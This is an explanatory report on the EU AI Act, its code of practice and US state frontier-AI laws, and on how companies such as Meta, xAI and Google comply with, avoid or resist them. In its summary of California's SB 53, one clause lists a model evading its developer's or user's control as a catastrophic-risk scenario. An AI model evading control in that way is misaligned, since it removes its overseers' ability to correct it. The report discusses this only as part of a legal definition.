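# How AI companies respond to binding transparency and security rules, and how their responses affect enforcement

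## What the rules require and whom they bind

Since August 2025, companies that build the most capable AI models have been legally required to disclose information about those models, manage the severe risks they may pose and protect them from theft. These duties come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, whose rules for such models began to apply that month, and from newer state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

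A model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which the company sets by training the model on text, images and other data. Training the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, which lawmakers count in arithmetic operations and use as a rough sign of how capable a model is, and therefore how much harm it could do.

Regulators get much of what they know about these models from the companies, so the success of the rules depends heavily on how the companies respond. A company may comply in full, do the least it can defend, withhold information it says is secret, or fight the rule in court or the legislature. Judging any of these responses requires knowing what the rules demand.

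### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the market. (US state laws use the word developer.) These duties concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

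Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. In the wording of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and what the evaluations found, and hand it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
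- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices in which rights holders refuse the mining of their works
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

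The training-data summary is the only document that providers must publish. They can keep the technical documentation on file until an authority requests it, and they must have a copyright policy but need not make it public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, need not prepare the documentation for authorities or for other companies. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

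That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class. A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is broad. It covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", where the harm can spread at scale.

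Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists a duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that the provider must notify the Commission.

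Neither article specifies how many evaluations are enough or how strong a company's defences must be to count as adequate. The Act leaves much of that detail to codes of practice and, later, to technical standards.

### How a voluntary code stands in front of binding duties

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The result is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the "EU code"). Signing it is voluntary. Providers have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign, but those that sign prove they have met them in a different way from those that don't.

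Article 53 allows a provider to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, applies the same arrangement to the systemic-risk duties.

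Two providers with equally capable models owe the same minimum documentation, which an annex to the Act sets out, even if only one of them signs the code. The signatory fills in the code's documentation form and provides it when the AI Office requests it. The other provider keeps records in its own format and has to persuade the Commission that its format and methods are adequate, without an agreed text to cite.

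Signing the code gives a provider limited protection. When a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authority presumes that it complies on the points the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Act attaches no such presumption to a code. The protection is weaker still on copyright: artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following the copyright chapter does not guarantee that a provider acts lawfully, because national courts and the EU's Court of Justice decide what copyright law means. The code's chapters also don't cover the training-data summary, which providers must supply whether or not they have signed the code or one of its chapters.

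The duties arrived in stages:

- From 2 August 2025, any provider releasing a new general-purpose model has had to comply.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

For a year, the duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. The overview describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. In December 2026, a company that released a model in July 2025 still has eight months before the duties apply to that model, while a rival that released a similar model a few weeks later can already face enforcement. The AI Omnibus amendments introduced a ban on "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, but did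 not change the wording of Article 53.

### The three chapters of the EU code

The transparency chapter turns the two documentation duties of Article 53 into a standard form. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, its training method, the source and volume of its data, and the computing power and energy it consumed. Signatories keep the documentation for at least ten years. When a company building on the model requests the information, signatories have 14 days to supply it unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. Publishing the form is recommended but optional.

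The copyright chapter's most concrete duties concern crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. A signatory's crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which pages crawlers may collect. They must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and they must skip sites that authorities in the EU have listed as persistent infringers. A signatory must also provide a contact point where rights holders can complain.

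The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is by far the most demanding. Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. The framework must define tiers of risk, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and specify which tiers the company will accept. If a model's risks are not acceptable under those criteria, the signatory may not proceed with the model until it has reduced them. The signatory must also send the AI Office a separate report on each model before release.

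This chapter requires a signatory to give the AI Office its complete, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, a duty that is easy to check. The public is entitled only to summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to reduce risk.

### California

California was the first US state to legislate on the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and on 29 September 2025 signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

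SB 53 covers fewer companies than the AI Act. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) contrasts this with the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. SB 53 also covers a narrower range of risks, leaving out harm to fundamental rights, which the EU includes. The statute (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

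Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, such as how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. The statute doesn't set the thresholds, so each company chooses its own and must then comply with the framework it publishes. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

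Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

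SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data and applies to many more companies, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. According to the legislature's digest of SB 53, AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation on their websites about the data used to train a generative AI system or service before making it, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and also covers systems released since 1 January 2022.

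### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amendment replaced the original article with a text close to California's, so older descriptions of the act can mislead. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

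The thresholds and the ten framework topics match California's, but the amended text from the New York State Senate is stricter in several places. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while a Californian one need only describe how the company "approaches" it. A developer that wants its own timetable for reporting on internal use needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so the duties may grow without a new statute. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal finding does not extend the deadline.

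New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which resembles a registration. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The developers share the cost of running the office.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which combines California's framework wording with New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement. It also requires an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such mandate in any state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework publication and audit requirements start a year later.

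All three states allow a federal rule to replace some or all of their own requirements. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking it becomes a violation of state law. In Illinois, a federal rule can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits. As with the EU code, following a designated federal rule would be optional, and the company would still be answerable for the result.

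The table sets the regimes side by side. "Public" means publication on the company's website or in a similarly open place.

| Regime | Who is covered | What must be disclosed | To whom | Incident deadline | Who enforces | From what date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation; information for companies building on the model; training-data summary | Authorities on request; those companies; public (summary only) | None | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; older models 2 August 2027 |
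| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | As above, plus notification and serious incidents; signatories also supply a safety framework and model reports | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the EU code sets deadlines by severity, such as 2 days for critical infrastructure | European Commission, through the AI Office | As above |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; transparency report; summaries of internal-use risk | Public; Office of Emergency Services (internal-use summaries and incidents) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
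| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Documentation of training data | Public | None | No enforcer named in the act | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General; the office for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
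| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and a redacted audit report | Public; state emergency management agency; Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General; the agency for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

### Two kinds of secrecy

Security and confidentiality are easy to confuse because both involve secrecy. These laws require AI companies to keep their models more secure from theft, but limit how much business information the companies can keep confidential from rivals, the public or the regulator.

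Security mainly means protecting a model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and train away its safeguards. Companies hold other valuable secrets, such as their training methods and code, but a thief who takes only those still needs the computing power to train a model. The three state frameworks must cover "unreleased model weights" and their unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes employees as well as hackers. Under the EU code, signatories must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups without government backing. They must keep up the protection until they retire the model or publish its weights, which anyone can then download without stealing them.

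Disputes over confidentiality are about who else may see information that the law requires a developer to give to someone. Article 53 requires the authorities to keep confidential any trade secrets they obtain. The state laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

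The rules allow companies to redact published documents on cybersecurity grounds. Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed public account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. But a company could also use these grounds to conceal poor defences, and a reader of the redacted document has little way to tell which reason applies.

The state laws also have a gap on the theft of model weights. In California, New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovers that an intruder has copied an unreleased model but nobody has yet been harmed, it does not have to report the theft under these acts unless the case fits another part of the definition, such as harm on a catastrophic scale. A signatory to the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office, because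 the code treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

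## Kinds of response, and why motive is hard to see

A company under one of these duties can do much more or much less than the text requires. Scholars have classified such responses for decades, mostly in tax, workplace safety and pollution control, and their work yields a scale of six responses that fits AI companies fairly well. The examples here are invented, but each concerns a real duty.

- Willing compliance: the company serves the purpose of the rule even where the text leaves it a choice. A signatory publishes its documentation form, although it need not.
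- Cautious compliance: the company does what the text requires and leaves a margin for error. A developer in New York can't tell whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and reports it within 72 hours anyway.
- Minimal compliance: the company does the least that it can defend. A provider fills in every field of the training-data summary and puts as little as possible in each.
- Creative compliance: the company meets the letter of the rule in a way that defeats its purpose. A signatory's safety framework needs a tier of risk above its current models, so the company describes one that no model could ever reach.
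- Avoidance: the company stays out of the rule's reach, or hides a breach. A developer stops a training run just short of 10^26 operations so that SB 53 does not apply.
- Resistance: the company openly refuses the rule, or tries to block, delay, weaken or overturn it. A provider rejects the Commission's request for information and asks a court to annul it.

All six terms describe conduct, even "willing" and "cautious", which sound like states of mind. They are ordered from conduct that serves a rule to conduct that openly opposes it, not by lawfulness or harm. Suing to overturn a rule is lawful, and a company can keep obeying the rule during the case. A hidden breach may do more damage than an open refusal, because the regulator knows about the refusal.

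### Where the scale comes from

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver listed five ways in which organisations respond to outside pressure, from the most passive to the most active: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Compromise includes bargaining and meeting part of a demand. Manipulation, which includes lobbying, means trying to change the demand or win over the people who make it. Oliver expected organisations to acquiesce when they stood to gain from it, and to resist when the people they depended on wanted incompatible things. An AI provider could easily face incompatible demands over its training data if rights holders want a detailed summary and the firms that sold it data want a vague one.

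Oliver's list has no obvious place for a company that obeys the letter of a rule in order to defeat its purpose. McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, called this creative compliance and distinguished it from committed compliance, capitulative compliance (the taxpayer complains but pays) and non-compliance. People who comply creatively search a law for gaps, exemptions and exact definitions, then rearrange their affairs to fit.

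One of her cases concerns a British disclosure law of the 1980s, which required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. To keep B's debts out of its accounts, A could split the shares equally with its bank, let the bank appoint half the directors, and give its own directors two votes each. A then controlled B without meeting either test. Parliament adopted a much broader definition in 1989, and companies responded by setting up 50-50 joint ventures and arguing that neither partner controlled them.

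A company that complies creatively claims it has not broken the law, and the regulator must defeat that claim before it can punish the company. Even if the company loses, it usually escapes the stigma of having ignored the law. Lawmakers often try to prevent this with broad principles, such as the AI Act's demand for a "sufficiently detailed" summary. McBarnet found that principles tend to turn back into detailed rules, because companies ask for guidance, the regulator supplies examples, and companies then work around the examples. The AI Office's template for training-data summaries could become another rule that companies work around.

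Kagan and Scholz (1984) gave three explanations for why companies break rules, based on interviews in the late 1970s with American inspectors and managers at sites including foundries, refineries and nursing homes. Some companies calculate, and break a rule when they expect to gain from it. Others disagree with the rule on principle. The rest are incompetent, because their managers don't know what the rule requires or can't get their staff to follow it. The suggested remedy differs by cause: deterrence for calculation, negotiation for disagreement and education for incompetence. Kagan and Scholz warned that choosing the wrong remedy can make matters worse.

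The researchers did not regard their sample as representative, but their interviews described a case that cost-benefit calculation alone does not easily explain. Three refineries in a single California county had sharply different violation rates, though inspectors visited each of them almost every day. The chance of detection was about the same at all three, although compliance may have cost more at some than at others. The managers' dealings with the agency also ranged from cooperation to resistance.

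The social psychologist Valerie Braithwaite calls the stance that people take towards an authority a motivational posture. Her five postures are commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game-playing. In *Taxation threat, motivational postures, and responsive regulation*, Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart treat a posture as a way of keeping one's distance from an authority. People explain that distance with a story that protects them from the authority's bad opinion.

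Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied small businesses in New Zealand and linked the posture of resistance to grievances about how the tax authority did its job, which fairer treatment could ease. But people who took the postures of game-playing or disengagement questioned why the authority should exist at all, and fairer treatment was unlikely to win them over.

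### Where the theories disagree

One disagreement concerns the developer that stops training just short of 10^26 operations. Oliver would call this avoidance, because the company has escaped the rule. McBarnet would probably call it creative compliance, because she sees arranging one's affairs to fall outside a definition as the central technique of creative compliance. Her label fits better if the company uses other methods to make the smaller model just as dangerous. If the model is less capable, the company has arguably done what lawmakers hoped for.

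They also differ on remedies. Kagan and Scholz would threaten the calculating company with penalties. McBarnet is less confident that regulators can penalize such a company, because one with good lawyers will comply creatively and contest every charge. She concludes that changing the law won't be enough while companies and their advisers treat it as raw material to work to their advantage. She may be right, but her conclusion gives a regulator little to act on this year. Braithwaite and her colleagues trace part of the problem to the regulator, because people experience its demands as a threat.

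In *Constructing Compliance*, Picciotto raises a more basic objection by questioning the practice of placing companies on a line from compliant to evasive. This practice assumes that everyone agrees on a rule's core meaning and disagrees only about borderline cases. Picciotto argues that companies, advisers and officials work out what a rule means as they apply it.

The objection is strongest where the AI rules are vaguest. Companies and the AI Office are still working out what "adequate" cybersecurity and "state-of-the-art" evaluation require, so a thin evaluation may be minimal compliance or an honest reading of the text. The objection is much weaker for deadlines, because a signatory that misses the five-day limit for sending the AI Office its safety framework is late however the rule is read.

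### Three companies and one thin report

Even when a company's conduct is clear, the reason for it may not be. Suppose three large frontier developers each publish a transparency report under California's SB 53. Each company summarizes its risk assessments in half a page. It reports that it tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and judged the risk acceptable, but it does not describe the tests or give results.

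The first company has forty pages of results. Its managers think that publishing more would help rivals and invite awkward questions, and they expect any penalty to hurt the company less than publishing would. The second company also has full results, but its lawyers believe that a state cannot force a company to publish opinions about risk, so it will publish only half a page until a court rules. The third company has published nearly everything it has. Its two evaluators, who had never tested for biological risk, asked the model a few dozen questions and weren't sure how to interpret the answers.

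| Why the report is thin | Effect of a large and likely fine | Effect of argument | Effect of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company calculates | It publishes more once the expected penalty exceeds the cost of disclosure | None, since it doesn't dispute the rule | Slight; it may treat a worked example as the new minimum |
| The company thinks the rule unlawful | It may publish more under protest, or sue | It may publish more if the regulator answers its objection, narrows the demand or wins in court | None, since it already knows how to write a full report |
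| The company lacks the skill | It may hire experts, or learn to hide its weakness | None, since it already accepts the rule | It runs better tests and has more to publish |

The regulator can do harm by being too lenient or too harsh. If it sends the first company a guide to good reporting, that company can stay silent for another year. If it fines the third company, it punishes the only one that held nothing back, and its next report may well be longer and vaguer.

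The half page is the same in each case, so the regulator needs other evidence to tell the companies apart. If it could demand the underlying test records, it could identify the third company, which has hardly any. The other two would still look alike, since both have full files and are unwilling to publish them. The first company could also borrow the second's constitutional objection, which sounds better than a wish to save money, and might even come to believe it. Kagan and Scholz noted that managers who have broken a rule for money sometimes persuade themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable.

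As a first step, the regulator could reasonably ignore motives and order all three companies to publish a proper summary. The public is equally uninformed in all three cases, and the regulator would learn something from how the companies react. Responsive enforcement, which starts with persuasion and turns to harsher measures only if a company won't cooperate, relies on this kind of learning. The drawback is that learning this way takes time. A calculating company can look cooperative for months, during which it may release another model.

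Companies' own explanations reveal only a little about their motives. In London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence*, businesses named ignorance of the law as the main cause of breaches of competition law. Some surely were ignorant, but ignorance is also the least embarrassing explanation, and a company that gives it can hope for guidance instead of a fine. Businesses ranked reputational damage and criminal sanctions as their main reasons for complying, with fines close behind, while the lawyers who advise them ranked fines first. Either the lawyers overrate fines because their job is to warn about penalties, or businesses don't want to appear calculating.

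Wenzel's *Motivation or rationalisation?* used a survey of 1,161 Australians to test whether ethics and social norms lead people to pay their taxes or only justify what suits them. It found that both play a complex role, which is some reason not to dismiss a stated principle as a pretext. But the survey studied individuals. A company's lawyers and press office have usually reviewed its statements of principle, so those statements are weaker evidence of what anyone there believes.

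A regulator also can't infer good faith from a company's internal arrangements. Several branches of American law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't. All three companies in the example could have a safety committee and a published safety framework, but the first might have them mainly to show the Attorney General.

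### One company, several responses

A real AI company can have several motives and respond in several ways at once, unlike the companies described so far. It can protect its model weights well, refuse to say much about the copyrighted works in its training data, and lobby against the rules on both.

A company can have consistent reasons for responding differently to different duties. Its weights are its most valuable property, so it would do much of what the security duty requires anyway. Disclosing training data can give evidence to rights holders who may sue. Lobbying costs little compared with either, and if it succeeds, it removes a duty altogether. Companies sometimes make these differences public. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. The scale therefore works best for one company's response to one duty, because an overall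 grade for the company would average out the differences that a regulator most needs to see.

Motives also differ between people in the same company. Safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors were more willing to change how a plant worked once the managers could say that the law required it. The rule helped those managers, whatever the sales department thought of it. Sales concerns can also limit safety testing. In the 1970s the tyre maker Firestone did not run the full range of tests on a new line of tyres, apparently in part because its sales officials wanted to release it before foreign competitors took more of the market. As a release date approaches, an AI company's evaluators could be helped by a rule or overridden by sales concerns, and a regulator that deals only with the legal department may never find out which.

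Studies of other regulated businesses mostly support this untidy picture. Tan and Braithwaite found that a small business in New Zealand could hold more than one posture towards tax, cooperating with the authority at some times and defying it at others. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes compliance as the product of several motives and of negotiation among several actors. Companies that train frontier models are very different from small businesses, so Tan and Braithwaite's finding may not apply to them in detail. If anything, a large company has more room for mixed motives, because it has more departments and answers to more people.

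If motives are mixed, a regulator probably shouldn't rely on only one of them. Parker and Nielsen examined how Australian businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Businesses that saw the ACCC as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Where businesses saw it as both strong and fair, both their attitudes towards compliance and their conduct improved. That is encouraging for regulators who want to combine penalties with persuasion, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC that way. Managers who already comply may also be more inclined to think the regulator fair, which would explain some of the effect.

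A company's record is of some use because conduct is easier to observe than motive. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) summarises a review by Kluin and colleagues of 33 long-term studies of corporate offending. In most of the studies, offending was common, and a few companies seemed to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Some companies' patterns of offending stayed stable over time, while others' changed. A poor record is therefore a good reason to examine a company more closely, but a weak basis for classifying it. AI regulators have little record to go on because the oldest of the duties dates only from August 2025.

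Simpson and van Rooij also draw attention to opportunity, which the three explanations of Kagan and Scholz leave out. Whatever its motive, a company will find it easier to file a thin report if nobody is in a position to notice. Criminologists use the term "capable guardians" for the people and bodies whose presence makes a violation harder, including other businesses and private organisations as well as the state. The annual independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028 could work this way. An auditor who reads the test records would find the first company's forty pages, the second company's full results and the third company's few dozen questions, without needing to know why any of them had published so little.

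## Signing, refusing and leaving a code of practice

The Commission publishes the names of companies that sign the EU code, so outsiders can easily check who has signed, though they can seldom tell why a company discloses so little. Whether to sign was also the first decision about the AI Act that all the large providers had to make at about the same time, in the weeks before their duties began in August 2025.

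### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list of signatories had 26 companies. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one company that had signed a single chapter.

| Response to the EU code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
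| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused publicly | Meta |
| Absent from the list without a public explanation | The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight small companies, among them Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, are no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so some of the eight may have done so. Others may have realised that they didn't provide a general-purpose model and so had no compliance to demonstrate. No large provider had left by September 2026.

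The number of signatories is a poor guide to safety, because the safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. A company without such a model may also sign that chapter, but the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover.

The Chinese developers have not explained their silence, so it is unclear whether it comes from principle, calculation or indifference. They may also have less to gain from signing, because the Act's open-source exemption already frees providers from preparing some of the documentation that the transparency chapter covers.

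### Meta's case against the code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the company's decision in a short LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, which TipRanks reproduced. He argued that the code creates legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said it will throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on them.

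The European Commission, by contrast, said when it published the code that signatories would have more legal certainty and less paperwork than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Kaplan didn't name the legal uncertainties, which makes the claim hard to assess. They might arise because a signatory makes dozens of specific promises, some of them open to interpretation, and the AI Office then checks whether it keeps them. A company that refuses to sign only has to comply with the law, but it has no agreed text to cite when the AI Office asks whether its measures are adequate. The Commission seems to have the better argument about providers that already do most of what the code requires, but a provider that plans to do less has more room to defend its measures if it doesn't sign.

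The official position also contradicts the claim that the code goes beyond the Act. According to that position, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This states an intention and doesn't prove that the code adds nothing. Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks or set a five-day deadline for handing them over, so Kaplan was right that the code contains requirements that the Act does not spell out. But the code binds only companies that choose to sign it. If Meta thinks a measure exceeds the Act, it can meet the Act in another way, as the Commission has said.

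Kaplan's prediction about innovation concerned the Act as much as the code. He cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". According to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*, the Commission kept to its timetable, and a spokesperson called the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark".

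The behavior of European model builders gives Kaplan's prediction only limited support. The companies he named mostly use AI models or build on them, while several European firms that train models, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, signed the code. Signing doesn't prove that they like the rules, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that Europe's main problem is a fragmented market and too little use of AI, rather than regulation, according to a Tech Policy Press article on US companies' lobbying over the drafts. Meta's refusal to sign could also do little to prevent the harm Kaplan feared, since Meta has the same duties whether or not it signs.

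The three arguments don't seem to fully explain the refusal. MLex pointed out that Meta refused even though the Commission had already made clear that a company could opt out of individual chapters. A company that objected only to particular measures could have signed the chapter it disliked least. Meta may have thought that even one signature would lend support to a project it considered misguided. It may also have thought that refusing would be useful. *Tech Policy Press* argued that officials had made the signatures of large technology companies the measure of the code's success, which let providers use the threat of not signing as leverage.

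Meta does not object to all codes of practice. In November 2026, the European Commission listed it among the 266 signatories of the AI Act's second code, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. xAI was not on the list. Labelling an image as artificial reveals nothing about a model's training data or how its developer assesses severe risks, so Meta probably found this code's commitments easier to keep.

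### Objections from companies that signed

xAI took a middle course. In a post on X, which appears in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025), it said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "over-reach".

xAI accepted by far the most demanding chapter and rejected the two lighter ones, including a transparency chapter that is mainly a form. This choice makes more sense if xAI was less worried about the work of complying than about who would benefit from it. A safety framework goes to the AI Office, while a copyright policy that names the company's crawlers and gives a contact point for complaints is useful to rights holders who might sue.

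The Commission gave a procedural reply, stating on its page on the code that xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. xAI must therefore still have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' refusals, but it has avoided publicly promising to do this in the ways the code sets out. The charge of over-reach is stronger for copyright than for the rest of the code, because the courts could read copyright law more narrowly than the code does. However, xAI did not name in its post any provision that it thought went too far.

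Google had similar worries but signed the whole code. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, attributed to its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could each chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. It also estimated that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034. The figure is for AI as a whole, and Google did not estimate how much the code would reduce it.

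The rules partly address each concern. A provider that thinks the copyright chapter departs from the law can decline to sign that chapter, as xAI did. The code requires signatories to report on a model before releasing it, but they do not need the AI Office's approval. The authorities' duty of confidentiality gives trade secrets some protection. Google can still reasonably worry about leaks and about how the AI Office will interpret the code. In its statement, Google expressed hope for the code "as applied" and promised to work with the AI Office to keep it proportionate.

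In *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Stieffatre reported both companies' objections, which were very similar on copyright. Google, Meta and xAI all said that the code would hurt innovation, yet Google signed all of it, xAI signed a third of it and Meta refused to sign. A company's public complaints about a rule are evidently a poor guide to whether it will accept the rule. The three may have decided differently because they expected different benefits from a good relationship with the regulator.

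### What signing buys and what refusing costs

The European Commission has been fairly open about what companies gain by signing the code. Its *General FAQ* says that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Signatories also benefit from "increased trust", because the Commission already knows what measures they have chosen. When it invited companies to sign, the Commission said that signing would bring more predictability and less administrative work.

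The AI Office also offered signatories some initial leniency. If a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the Office would not necessarily treat the commitments as broken. It would assume good faith and help the company catch up. The FAQ gives the example of cybersecurity, where new protections can take a long time to install. For a company with weak defences in August 2025, this leniency may have mattered more than any reduction in paperwork.

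Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A company that kept its commitments could expect some credit, but signing and then ignoring them might count against it.

A provider that refuses to sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The FAQ suggests doing this with a "gap analysis", which compares the provider's measures with those in the code. Refusing therefore gives a provider much less freedom than it seems to. Meta, for example, could assess a model's risks in its own way, but it can expect to explain every departure from the code it rejected. The code becomes a standard of comparison even for companies that never signed it, which is presumably what the spokesperson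 meant by a benchmark.

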